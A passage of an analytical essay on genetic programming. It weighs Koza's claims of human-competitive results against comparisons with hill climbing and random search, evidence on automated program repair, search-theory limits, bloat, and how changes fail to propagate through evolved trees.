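The finished designs were small: 14 components in the filter, four lenses in the eyepiece, 16 steps in a sorting network for seven items. Work on larger objects mostly began with something people had made. Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and colleagues won gold at the 2009 Humies for repairing software bugs, but the system started with an existing program and, as Kannappan and colleagues point out, used its working parts to fix the faulty one.

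As with the multiplexer, solving one problem didn't help the system solve the next unless a person looked at the result and changed the ingredients. Only the software, a faster computer and the researchers' experience carried over.

### Koza's reply

Koza argues that choosing functions and terminals that work doesn't require deep knowledge of a field, because groups in many fields succeeded with the notation engineers already used. The lens project's representation included only the standard way of writing down a lens, with no laws of optics, ray-tracing mathematics or designers' rules of thumb. Koza accepts that such notations may not be the most efficient, but takes their success as a sign that GP will transfer easily to other design problems. They also make the results readable to engineers. Koza's group used the word "routine" in the titles of its work to mean that moving to a new problem,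 even in another field, took little human effort.

Koza has a good point about the representation. The same basic algorithm handled circuits, lenses, antennas and controllers, which few other AI methods of the 1990s could match. But the optics that Koza left out of the representation was in the simulator, which applied it to every candidate. Relying on an existing simulator is convenient, but it limits the method to fields that people understand well enough to have written a simulator. Koza's list of promising areas for GP includes those with "good simulators" and those where the objective is clear. Transferring the method also took some effort, since the recent circuit patents still needed programming in 2001.

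Kannappan and colleagues looked at the same question across the Humies winners and disagreed with Koza about what to aim for. Koza's group had praised GP for a high ratio of artificial to human intelligence, that is, a lot of output for a little human input. The winners often did the opposite. Many of them built in as much expert knowledge as they could and used evolution to combine it in new ways. Kannappan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask what the machine added, and adopt a rule from Moshe Sipper, one of the paper's authors:

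$$A - I \ge M_\varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is the intelligence of the result, $I$ is the intelligence people put in, and $M_\varepsilon$ is a "meaningful epsilon", a gain that may be small but matters, such as 1 or 2% more transistors in a chip design. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula only expresses an attitude. Spector and Sipper's emphasis on human knowledge is more convincing because they had won eight Humies between them and had no reason to play down what evolution contributed.

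It also changes what the results say about computing. If the best results come from adding expert knowledge, then a larger computing budget is one way to improve them and a better representation is another. The filter, lens and antenna cases don't tell us how to divide the credit. (Whether evolution was even the right kind of search for them is a separate matter.)

### Did faster computers bring more results?

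Koza's forecast of an "increasing flow" of human-competitive results rested on simple arithmetic. If computing capacity doubled every 18 months, an 80-hour run, like those that duplicated the recent circuit patents, would take about 48 minutes in 2020 and under a minute in 2030. (Koza gives 48 seconds, but the arithmetic comes to 29.)

The Humies are the obvious place to look for that flow, though an imperfect measure of it. The number of prizes isn't very informative, since the organisers share out a fixed sum. The number of entries and the winners' methods are more useful. SIGEVO, the professional body for evolutionary computation, reported that the 2025 prizes totalled $10,000 and that there were eight finalists from 15 entries. In the table, GP includes close variants such as grammatical evolution, but not genetic improvement, which edits existing software.

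| Years | Entries a year | Awards | Awards for work using GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | 11.7 | 42 | 22 |
| 2019–2025 | 16.3 | 24 | 11 |
| 2026 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Entries rose by about 40% between the first two periods, while computing capacity would have grown around 500-fold on Koza's assumption about hardware. Koza never said entries would keep pace with computing, but an increase this small could easily come from publicity or a growing research community. The fall to nine in 2026 coincides with the tougher criteria, but one year isn't enough to separate their effect from chance.

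GP's share of the awards held steady at about half in both of the longer periods. (The Humies list no method for the winners of 2016 to 2018.) GP won gold in 2019, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026, the last in combination with evolution strategies, for work on wireless networks, machine-learning algorithms, numerical solvers for wave equations, biomedical image analysis and the computation of mathematical functions. Language models have also begun to appear among the winners, with a silver award in 2025 for a system in which a large language model generates optimisation algorithms.

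The quality of the winners is harder to judge across fields. Many are clearly useful, and several look more useful than another copy of an old filter. But they don't look like steps toward a general method, because each solves one kind of problem with a representation and a test made for it. The forecast failed most clearly in analog circuits, Koza's own showcase. They made up almost a third of the 2010 list, yet the last analog design among the listed Humies winners dates from 2006, and it came from a genetic algorithm rather than genetic programming. Almost any laboratory could eventually afford runs that had once needed a thousand processors for three days, but no visible stream of evolved circuits followed.

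The Humies winners show only scattered signs of industrial use. Of the 42 winners up to 2013, Kannappan and colleagues classify 33 as purely academic, six as government work and three as involving industry. One of those three was a classifier for defects on semiconductor wafers, which Sipper developed with an industrial partner. Among later entries, a 2017 paper describes genetic improvement in a live software system, and another from that year, which won bronze, used evolution to raise the share of website visitors who become customers. Google researchers won gold in 2021 and 2026. The Humies accept only published work, so a company that used GP for its own designs without publishing would not appear among the winners.

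## Would simpler search have done as well?

A successful GP run shows that the ingredients, the test and the computing were together enough to produce an answer, but not that breeding programs contributed much. To find out, someone has to try a simpler method with the same ingredients, test and number of fitness evaluations. If that succeeds too, most of the credit belongs to the people who chose the ingredients and the test.

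Researchers compared evolutionary methods with simpler search less often than one might expect. Juels and Wattenberg complained that designers of genetic algorithms often compared them only with a very naive method, such as random search, or with nothing at all. As late as 2019, *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search* reported finding only one study that compared genetic programming with random search at fitting formulas to data, and that study gave no details of its random search.

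Random search is a weak baseline. On the multiplexer it would need about 350 trillion draws, so any method that builds on partial success will beat it. Hill climbing is a more useful baseline because, like GP, it builds on partial success, but it has no population or crossover between fit parents.

### Lang's challenge

One chapter of Koza's 1992 book compares GP with random search on all 256 Boolean functions of three inputs. According to Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, GP did better on all but a few of the simplest functions, which both methods solved easily. Koza sampled only random programs with 41 nodes, assuming they were typical. Langdon and Poli tested this assumption by sampling up to 10 million programs at each of many sizes. It held, since above a minimum size the share of programs that compute a given function hardly changes with length.

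The comparison was sound, but random search was a weak baseline. Lang (1995), in *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem*, compared GP with hill climbing instead and found hill climbing more efficient on the same task. Lang's method kept only the best program so far and crossed it with random programs. This "headless chicken" crossover worked better than crossing the best program with other fit ones. Lang suggested that fragments of good programs may have no special value when transplanted into other programs, at least on this task. If so, the population was mostly a compute-intensive source of random changes.

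On 11 July 1995, at the conference where Lang's four-page paper appeared, Koza handed out a 24-page answer, *A Response to the ML-95 paper*. Three years later Langdon and Poli cited both papers without taking sides. But Juels and Wattenberg had found much the same thing as Lang on a different problem.

### The multiplexer again

Juels and Wattenberg compared 100 runs of their own hill climber with GP figures from two sets of runs that Koza had published. The table gives the share of runs that had found a correct program for the 11-input multiplexer.

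| Fitness evaluations | GP, 54 runs | GP, 21 runs | Hill climbing, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | not given | not given | 61% |
| 40,000 | 28% | about 60% | 98% |
| 60,000 | 78% | 100% | 99% |
| 80,000 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The most striking comparison, 98% against 28%, uses the worse of Koza's two series. The other series, which chose parents slightly differently, had solved the problem in about 60% of runs by 40,000 evaluations and had caught up with hill climbing by 60,000. On average, hill climbing needed 19,235 evaluations and Koza's better series needed 46,667, about 2.4 times as many. That isn't a huge gap, but a population of 4,000 and crossover were supposed to reduce the number of evaluations needed.

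Juels and Wattenberg offer part of an explanation, which is that their hill climber never reaches a dead end. It can always repair one wrong case without spoiling the others. Suppose a leaf $q$ gives the wrong bit on a single input $X$. The climber can take these steps:

1. Replace $q$ with `(IF q q q)`, which always gives the same output as $q$.
2. Change the condition, bit by bit, into an expression $E$ that is 1 on $X$ and 0 on every other input. Both branches are still $q$, so the output and the score stay the same.
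3. Change the first branch to `(NOT q)`. The leaf's output now flips on $X$ and nowhere else.

Most of these steps don't improve the score, so a hill climber that accepted only improvements could get stuck at the first step that didn't. The proof shows only that a route exists, and fixing 2,048 cases one at a time would take a very long time. In practice the climber found larger improvements, and its correct programs averaged 88 nodes, compared with 22 for the compact solution.

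Evaluation counts also leave out running time, which mattered to Koza's group. With 4,000 processors, a population of 4,000 can complete 20 generations in about the time of 20 evaluations. A basic hill climber makes its 19,235 evaluations one after another. It could test many changes at once and keep one of the good ones, but some of that work would be wasted. A population can therefore finish sooner on a parallel machine even when it does more computing in total.

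### Changing the encoding

Juels and Wattenberg also compared their hill climber with a genetic algorithm by Fang, Ross and Corne on job-shop scheduling. In this problem, each job has to visit a set of machines in a fixed order, each machine handles one task at a time, and the aim is to finish everything as early as possible.

Fang and colleagues wrote a schedule as a string of numbers. Each number picks a job from a circular list of unfinished jobs and schedules its next task. Jobs leave the list when they finish, so changing an early number can change which jobs the later numbers refer to. The hill climber instead used a row of coloured markers, with one colour per job and one marker per task. The row, read from left to right, gives the order in which to place the tasks. The climber changes a schedule by moving one marker to a new position.

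Juels and Wattenberg then built a second genetic algorithm that used the markers. Its crossover moves a marker in one parent to the position that the same marker occupies in the other. All three methods had 150,000 evaluations per run, and lower numbers are better:

| Average finishing time | 10 jobs, 10 machines | 20 jobs, 5 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, number strings | 977 | 1,215 |
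| Hill climbing, markers | 967 | 1,202 |
| Genetic algorithm, markers | 956 | 1,193 |
| Best known schedule | 930 | 1,165 |

Hill climbing beat the published genetic algorithm, and the new genetic algorithm beat hill climbing. The gap is 21 or 22 units between the two genetic algorithms and 9 to 11 between the two methods that use markers, so the encoding seems to have mattered about twice as much as the search rule. This isn't a clean experiment, since the new genetic algorithm also chose and crossed parents differently from the old one. Still, the genetic algorithm did best here only after someone had worked out a good encoding for a simpler method.

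The longer 1994 version of the paper covers two more test problems, and hill climbing did better on both. One was to split a network of 100 points into two groups so that the links between the groups had the greatest total weight. With 50,000 evaluations per run, hill climbing found the best split in 60 runs out of 100, and a published genetic algorithm found it in 6. The other problem was to assign documents to processors. The original program had been lost in a computer crash, so Juels and Wattenberg wrote their own genetic algorithm, which did better than the published results but worse than their hill climber.

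In GP, the choice of functions can have an even larger effect. Langdon and Poli generated random programs for the even-6 parity problem, which asks whether an even number of six input bits are 1. When the available functions were AND, OR, NAND and NOR, 90% of the programs scored exactly 32 out of 64 and hardly any scored far from that, so a search that relies on partial credit would get almost no guidance. When Langdon and Poli added XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the scores spread out and random sampling alone began to find complete solutions.

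### Problems built for crossover

Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed the "Royal Road" functions so that crossover could combine parts of the answer from different candidates. The simplest function scores a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if it is all 1s and nothing otherwise.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report, to their surprise, that their genetic algorithm averaged 61,334 evaluations to find the full string, while a hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time averaged 6,179. Two stricter kinds of hill climbing never found it within 256,000 evaluations.

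They then worked out why. The climber needs about 301 evaluations to complete a single block on its own. With eight blocks, a flip is useful only if it lands in an unfinished one, and this becomes rarer as the string fills up. The expected total is

$$301 \times 8 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 6{,}549$$

which is close to the measured figure. For comparison, they imagined an ideal genetic algorithm that draws a fresh random string each time, recognises any completed block and immediately adds it to a saved string. Every draw tests all eight blocks at once, so the factor of 8 disappears:

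$$2^8 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 696$$

The ideal version of the genetic algorithm is about nine times as fast as the hill climber, but the real one took nearly ninety times as long as the ideal. Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to "hitchhiking". When one string completes a block, selection spreads copies of the whole string through the population, including any wrong bits in its other blocks. Soon most candidates have the same wrong bits in the same places, and crossover has nothing useful to combine.

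Mitchell and colleagues redesigned the function to reduce this effect. The new version had 128 bits and gave small, equal rewards for completing single blocks, then pairs, then groups of four and eight. The genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth level in a million evaluations. This is a modest success, given that experts had designed the function for the purpose, and they call the results preliminary.

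There are clearer cases. Prügel-Bennett (2004), in *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing*, describes a problem in which the score rises steadily toward the answer except for a series of hurdles. A genetic algorithm did better than two kinds of hill climbing even without crossover, and with crossover it did much better. Prügel-Bennett, in *Benefits of a Population*, later gave a simple example that shows the mechanism. It uses blocks of seven bits, and a block's score depends on how many of them are 1:

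| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In each block, all 1s is the best answer, but all 0s is nearly as good, and a climber that reaches all 0s is stuck because changing any one bit lowers the score. From a random start, a block ends up as all 1s with probability 21/32. With 64 blocks, the chance that a climber gets all of them right is $(21/32)^{64}$, or about two in a trillion. (Prügel-Bennett gives an even smaller number.) Restarting the climber is therefore hopeless, although each run gets about 42 of the 64 blocks right.

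A population helps here because different climbers fail on different blocks. The best method Prügel-Bennett tried combined crossover with short bursts of hill climbing in place of mutation, and it found the perfect string in almost every run. An ordinary genetic algorithm did much worse, and was less successful than simulated annealing, a version of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as the run goes on. This was again because the population became too uniform.

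A single candidate doesn't get stuck on the first Royal Road function, so it can collect all the blocks, and there is no gain from finding them separately. Crossover has more to offer on Prügel-Bennett's block problem, where a single candidate does get stuck and a block that is right in one string is still right when copied to the same place in another. The multiplexer is like the first Royal Road function, since the climber has no dead ends there. With program trees, crossover may also fail to preserve useful parts, because a subtree can do something quite different in a new program. Lang's result suggests that this happened on Koza's three-input functions.

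### Repairing software

The same dispute arose over a much more practical problem, repairing software bugs. The work that won gold at the 2009 Humies grew into GenProg, which Forrest and Claire Le Goues helped to develop. GenProg takes a faulty C program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and evolves a patch. Each candidate is a list of edits that delete, insert or replace whole statements. GenProg copies statements from elsewhere in the same program instead of writing new ones, and it concentrates its edits on statements that run during the failing tests. Fitness is a weighted count of the tests passed.

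*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) tested GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code, and reported repairs for 55. The whole experiment cost $403 at public cloud prices, or $7.32 per successful repair. Successful repairs took 96 minutes on average.

Two years later Qi, Mao and colleagues replaced the genetic search with random search and called the result RSRepair. On 24 of the bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed, random search needed fewer trial patches and fewer test runs in 23. They recommended that everyone who proposes an optimisation method for repair should compare it with random search. (In 2026 researchers found that simple sampling could also match code evolution, in which a language model writes the variants.)

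Qi, Long and colleagues (2015; a different Qi) examined both systems' patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects GenProg had reportedly repaired, none of the patches produced the right outputs even on the tests used to accept them. Some of those tests checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not what it had printed. GenProg had produced a correct patch for 2 of the 105 defects, and RSRepair for 2 of its 24. At the original cloud prices, GenProg's correct repairs therefore cost about $200 each.

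Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass the tests properly, 104 amounted to deleting something, such as a line of code or the rest of a function. Some of the deletions opened security holes. Qi, Long and colleagues wrote a much simpler system, Kali, that could only delete. It found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for 3.

The search rule was probably the least of GenProg's problems. Most of the defects came with a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed every test but one. A candidate that was partway to a good repair usually scored no better than one that wasn't, so selection couldn't favor it, as with the pass-or-fail multiplexer. Qi, Long and colleagues point out that genetic search easily turns into random search in this situation.

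Correct patches were also scarce among the candidates GenProg could write. A later system by the same group could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only 3 of those. When Qi, Long and colleagues strengthened the tests and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. More computing would not have helped much with either problem. Another system, Prophet, learned from a large collection of human patches which kinds of change tend to be right, and correctly repaired 14 of the defects.

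### The missing comparison

Most of the problems on which simpler search did as well are small, and some are artificial. Small problems can be checked very thoroughly. Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, listed every distinct formula up to a limit and compared GP with random draws from the list. GP visited only a small fraction of the distinct formulas and kept re-scoring ones equivalent to formulas it had already tried. They found this waste in a space small enough to list completely, whereas nobody can list all the circuits that Koza's trees could build.

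Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison for those circuits. Other groups had used simulated annealing to design circuits, but a proper test would need the same building functions, the same simulator and the same number of evaluations as Koza's runs. Without one, we can only guess from the results on smaller problems, which conflict.

The low-pass filter seems well suited to hill climbing, since each added part helped a little. But adding a part may require changing the values of several others. A climber that makes one change at a time could then get stuck, and different climbers would get stuck on different circuits, as in Prügel-Bennett's block problem. Louis and Rawlins defined a class of problems that are easy for genetic algorithms with crossover and hard for hill climbers, and argued that some problems involving trade-offs belong to it. Engineering design involves many trade-offs.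 A controller, for example, has to respond quickly without overshooting.

There is good evidence that GP's success on small Boolean problems owed little to its population, but whether the same is true of the large runs remains open. The group could have tested this with fairly little computing time. The 23 successful runs that Bennett and colleagues listed used 36 petacycles in total, so a hill-climbing run of equal size for each would have taken the Parsytec about 82 days, though several repeats of each would have been better. Today, a 16-core desktop computer running at 4 GHz could do the same amount of computing in about a week. Rebuilding the group's software and simulators would probably take longer than the runs.

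## Why does each increase in computing buy so little in program search?

The number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length that a huge increase in computing lets a blind search reach only slightly longer ones. Suppose a GP system has four functions that each take two arguments, and five terminals. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, used a set of this size to evolve programs for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). A tree with $n$ functions has $n+1$ terminals, and the number of different trees is

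$$C(n) \times 4^n \times 5^{n+1}$$

Here $C(n)$ is the $n$th Catalan number, which counts the shapes the tree can take. The other factors count the ways to fill in the functions and terminals.

| Functions | Total nodes | Different trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 11 | 672 million |
| 10 | 21 | 8.6 × $10^{17}$ |
| 20 | 41 | 3.4 × $10^{36}$ |

Each function added to a program multiplies the number of possible programs by nearly 80. The choice of function contributes a factor of 4, the choice of the extra terminal a factor of 5, and the increase in possible tree shapes a factor that approaches 4.

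The longest run by Koza's group used about 8.6 × $10^{17}$ clock cycles. If testing a program took one cycle, which is far faster than any real test, that run could have tried each tree with ten functions once. Now give the same search 130,660 times as much computing, the full increase that Koza reported between 1987 and 2002. It would finish the trees with 11 and 12 functions and get through about a third of those with 13. The general figure is

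$$\frac{\ln 130{,}660}{\ln 80} \approx 2.7 \text{ extra functions}$$

This calculation makes long programs look harder to search than they are, because the number of solutions also grows with length. Langdon and Poli found that, above a minimum size, the share of programs at each score stays about the same, both for Boolean functions and for programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. So if one in a million programs with 50 nodes is a solution, about one in a million with 100 nodes is too, and random search needs about a million tries at either length.

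But the share depends on the problem and can be tiny. On even-6 parity without XOR, the best program in Langdon and Poli's random samples got 37 of the 64 cases right. Parity is also hard for evolution. Poli, Page and Langdon's *Smooth Uniform Crossover, Sub-Machine Code GP and Demes* cites Koza's estimate that standard GP needs about ten times as many evaluations for each input added to a parity problem. Each added input also doubles the number of test cases, so the work grows about twentyfold. At that rate, 130,660 times as much computing is enough for just under four more inputs.

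### When evolution beats enumeration

Evolution still does much better than listing every program. Here is a compact solution to the Fibonacci problem:

```
(ADD (SRF (SUB J 1) 1) (SRF (SUB J 2) 0))
```

J is the position in the sequence. SRF returns the program's earlier answer at the position given by its first argument, or returns its second argument if there is no such answer. The solution has five functions, so testing every tree up to its size would take at most 683 million evaluations. In Langdon's tuning runs, a population of 50,000 produced a correct program within 50 generations about 47% of the time, which works out to about 5.3 million evaluations per success, less than a hundredth of that maximum.

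More computing didn't make the search much more efficient. With a population of 2,000, 1.3% of runs succeeded, or about 7.7 million evaluations per success. A population 25 times as large reduced the evaluations needed per success by only about 30%, so most of the extra computing did what a larger number of small runs would have done.

Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, measured how the time to a solution depends on $D$, the share of possible programs that solve the problem. In two systems, the number of generations rose roughly as $1/\sqrt{D}$. If working programs become 100 times rarer, random search needs 100 times as many draws, while evolution needs about ten times as many generations. Evolution's advantage is large, but the computing it needs still grows quickly if each step up in difficulty makes working programs many times rarer.

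The advantage depends on small changes to a program producing informative changes in its score. Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Why "Building Blocks" Don't Work on Parity Problems*, studied a case where they don't. They built programs using only a function ideal for parity, such as EQ, which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal. With an even number of inputs, a program that uses only EQ scores either full marks or exactly half, because repeated inputs cancel in pairs. If every input appears an odd number of times, the program is correct. If any input appears an even number of times, the output ignores it, but the right answer flips whenever that input flips, so the program is right exactly half the time.

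About one long random program in $2^n$ solves the version with $n$ inputs, or one in 64 for six inputs and one in a billion for 30. All the others get the same score, so selection cannot favor any of them, and GP does no better than random search. An expert who supplied only the perfect ingredient would have made the large versions practically impossible to solve.

### Building blocks

Holland developed a theory of how crossover combines good parts of bit strings, and *An Overview of Schema Theory* (White, 2014) defines its terms. A schema is a pattern such as 1\*\*0, in which \* matches either bit. A building block is a short schema with few fixed positions, whose strings score better than average. According to the building block hypothesis, good genetic algorithms combine building blocks to form better solutions.

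Holland's schema theorem gives a minimum for the number of copies of a schema $H$ to expect in the next generation:

$$E[m(H,t+1)] \;\ge\; m(H,t)\,\frac{f(H,t)}{\bar f(t)}\left(1 - p_c\,\frac{d}{\ell-1}\right)(1-p_m)^{o}$$

Here $m(H,t)$ is the current number of copies of the pattern $H$, and $f(H,t)/\bar f(t)$ is the average score of strings with the pattern divided by the average score of the whole population. Strings have length $\ell$, and the pattern has $o$ fixed positions, with distance $d$ between the first and the last. The crossover and mutation rates are $p_c$ and $p_m$.

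For example, a pattern with eight fixed bits might score 20% above average in a population of 65-bit strings, with a crossover rate of 0.7 and no mutation. If the eight bits are next to each other, then $d = 7$ and the expected number of copies grows by at least about 11% per generation. If they are spread over the whole string, any cut might break the pattern, and the theorem guarantees an average of only 0.36 copies in the next generation for each current copy.

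The schema theorem is weaker than the building block hypothesis. It predicts only one generation ahead, and it accounts for how often crossover destroys a pattern but not how often crossover combines two patterns. Riccardo Poli and others later derived exact versions that include crossover's constructive effects. White, who thinks critics have treated schema theory unfairly, says the hypothesis is vague enough that some interpretations of it might be true.

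The building-block idea fits trees less well than strings, because subtree crossover can put a part anywhere in another program. On the multiplexer, `(IF a0 d5 d4)` is useful only where a2 is 1 and a1 is 0, and elsewhere it outputs the wrong data bits. Trees also vary in size and shape, so a pattern that is compact in one program may be easy to break in another. *The Trouble Aspects of a Building Block Hypothesis for Genetic Programming* derives a schema theorem for trees and concludes that the building-block account of GP rests on "empirically questionable statistical assumptions".

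Experiments mostly support this criticism, including Lang's with headless chicken crossover. Poli and colleagues report that Kumar Chellapilla replaced crossover with several kinds of mutation, which cut the evaluations needed for five-input parity from 6.5 million to 2.1 million. Long runs don't seem to help either. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved programs for the six-input multiplexer problem for up to 100,000 generations and saw no sign of building blocks.

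### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems of 1997 are the best-known general limit on search. Roughly, they prove that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible ways to assign the scores. Whichever candidate a method tests first, it finds a 1 on the first test in four of the eight cases. It finds a 1 on the second test in two more cases and on the third in one more, and in the last case there is no 1 to find. No testing order improves these figures, because when all assignments are equally likely, the scores of tested candidates give no information about untested ones.

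GP may still beat random search on real problems, because the no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems, meaning every way of assigning scores to candidates, and nearly all of these are pure noise. Langdon and Poli gave up the idea of testing the theorems on Boolean functions because, even if the candidates are just the 256 functions of three inputs and scores run from 0 to 8, there are $9^{256}$, or about $10^{244}$, possible problems. Koza and Lang had tried only 256, all built by counting matches with a target, and GP, hill climbing and random search did not perform equally on them. The theorems also assume that a method never tests the same candidate twice, but GP often does.

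The theorems imply that a search method can beat random search only by exploiting some regularity in the problem. In GP, that regularity has to come from the representation and the test. A faster computer tries more candidates but doesn't supply the regularity.

### What one evaluation teaches

An evaluation can take seconds of simulation, but selection uses very little of the result. In tournament selection, which Langdon used, the system draws a few programs at random and selects the one with the best score as a parent. Comparing two programs shows only which one scored better, so it provides at most one bit of information.

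Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, turned this observation into a limit on how fast such methods can work. Suppose the task is to find the best values for $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, each to within a precision $\varepsilon$. There are about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ distinguishable answers. After $n$ comparisons, a method can have reached at most $2^n$ different outcomes, so it needs

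$$n \ge d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

comparisons, ignoring a small term for the chance of failure. Put another way, each comparison can shrink the error by a factor of $2^{-1/d}$ at best. With 1,000 numbers to set, that is a reduction of about 0.07%.

The bound also shows why large populations can waste computing. If a system keeps only the best of $\lambda$ children, each generation provides at most $\log_2 \lambda$ bits. That is about 10 bits for a thousand children and 20 for a million, so a thousand times as many processors can only halve the minimum number of generations. Keeping many survivors helps, but selection still yields at most about one bit per evaluation. Teytaud and Gelly show that methods using the full ranking of the population can do better, at least on functions they designed for the purpose.

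Koza's multiplexer runs chose parents at random, weighted by score, so they used more information than comparisons between programs provide. But a score between 0 and 2,048 carries only about 11 bits, and the argument applies to any method that gets a limited number of bits at each step.

A gradient provides much more, giving the direction and steepness of improvement for every adjustable number at once. Nesterov (2011) notes in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, later published with Vladimir Spokoiny, that programmers have had an automatic way to compute gradients since the early 1980s. For any function built from smooth steps, computing the whole gradient takes at most four times as much work as computing the function itself.

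Nesterov's own methods don't use gradients. They nudge all the values at once in a random direction, measure how the score changes, and then move along that direction in proportion to the change. On convex (bowl-shaped) problems, they usually need at most $n$ times as many iterations as gradient methods, where $n$ is the number of values to set. The table compares the two results.

| Numbers to set | Fewest comparisons for a precision of 1/1,000 | Upper limit on slowdown without gradients |
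|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 1,000,000 times |

When a search has a million numbers to adjust, computing a gradient takes about as much computation as four evaluations. A gradient-free method could need a million steps to match one gradient step, at two evaluations each, so it could take up to 500,000 times as much computation. This is the worst case in Nesterov's analysis. Later work reduced the penalty for some problems to about the square root of $n$, the number of values being adjusted, which is a factor of about a thousand here. The disadvantage still grows with the size of the problem.

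GP can't simply switch to gradients, because there is no smooth path from AND to OR. Picking one tree out of the 8.6 × $10^{17}$ with ten functions takes only 60 perfectly informative comparisons, but Koza's GP needed an average of 46,667 evaluations to solve the multiplexer, whose compact solution is about the same size. Most evaluations must therefore provide far less than the one-bit maximum. For example, 90% of random programs score exactly 32 on even-6 parity, so at least 81% of comparisons between two of them end in a tie.

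### Bloat

Programs also tend to grow during a run without getting better, which researchers call bloat. Langdon let ten Fibonacci runs continue for 1,000 generations with no limit on program size and examined one evolved tree from each.

| Run | Nodes | Levels | Total error over 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,035 | 663 | 20 |
| 2 | 4,347 | 160 | 10 |
| 3 | 23,289 | 220 | 184 |
| 4 | 131,159 | 449 | 130 |
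| 5 | 77,479 | 454 | 632 |
| 6 | 51,697 | 626 | 0 |
| 7 | 771 | 33 | 0 |
| 8 | 35,727 | 425 | 0 |
| 9 | 53,305 | 485 | 0 |
| 10 | 23,377 | 360 | 0 |

The largest tree had errors and the smallest was correct. The compact solution above has 11 nodes. Each run had scored about 50 million programs, roughly ten times the average number scored per success in the tuning runs, and half of these trees still had errors.

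Bloat makes each evaluation take more computing. If programs grow from 50 nodes to 50,000, the same computing budget allows a thousandth as many evaluations, unless the system can avoid repeating calculations.

Researchers have several explanations for why programs grow, but no agreed theory. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) review the main ones in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*. One explanation follows from the counting argument. When a run stops finding better programs, it drifts among programs that score the same as the best so far. Far more of these are long than short, so programs tend to grow. Another explanation is that padding protects programs from crossover, which damages them more often than it improves them. A program padded with code that has no effect is more likely to have children that work as well as it does, though the padding also makes improvements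 less likely.

A third explanation is that subtree crossover produces many tiny programs, which are nearly always useless. Selection discards them, and this raises the average program size. Crossover can't change the average size by itself, because on average it removes as much code as it adds.

All three explanations of bloat depend on selection, and Banzhaf and Bakurov report earlier work showing that bloat doesn't occur when the system ignores fitness. This dependence may also explain why Langdon's 2017 runs suggested a limit to bloat. Some programs in those runs grew to more than 100 million nodes, but for tens or even hundreds of generations at a time every program in the population behaved identically, so there were no fitness differences for selection to act on.

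The usual remedies for bloat are a cap on program size, as Koza used, or a penalty for length, called parsimony pressure. The right penalty depends on the problem, since programs still bloat if it is too small and the system evolves tiny, useless programs if it is too large. Banzhaf and Bakurov instead simplify evolved trees without putting the simplified versions back into the run, and find much smaller working programs inside them.

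### Changes that disappear

Large trees would be hard to improve even with unlimited computing. Langdon tested this on the ten Fibonacci trees, which have 487,186 nodes in total, using 20 test cases for each tree. For every node and test case, Langdon replaced the node's value with a random 32-bit number and checked whether the program's output changed. Of the 9,743,720 injected errors, 99.7% left the output unchanged. Adding 1 to the value instead gave almost the same result.

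The explanation is that a change has to survive every function between its location and the root:

1. A mutation or crossover changes the value that some subtree returns.
2. The function above combines this value with another one. Most functions lose information when they do this, since 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8.
3. Sometimes the function returns the same value as before. For example, if `(MUL 0 X)` is part of the tree, no change to X can have any effect.
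4. Once that happens, every function higher up gets the same inputs as before, and the change has no effect on the program's output or its score.

Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation. In the Fibonacci trees, most changes stopped at an SRF function. If SRF's first argument is −3, there is no answer at that position, so SRF returns its default value. Adding 1 makes the argument −2, where there is no answer either, so SRF still returns its default. Among the errors made by adding 1 that stopped at the same function on all 20 cases, a fifth stopped at a multiplication by zero and nearly all the rest at an SRF that kept returning its default.

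The share of changes that survived fell exponentially with the number of levels they had to travel, between $e^{-\text{depth}/3}$ and $e^{-\text{depth}/5}$ depending on the tree. Each level therefore removed 18% to 28% of the changes that reached it.

| Levels to travel | Share of changes that survive |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% to 37% |
| 10 | 4% to 14% |
| 20 | 0.1% to 2% |
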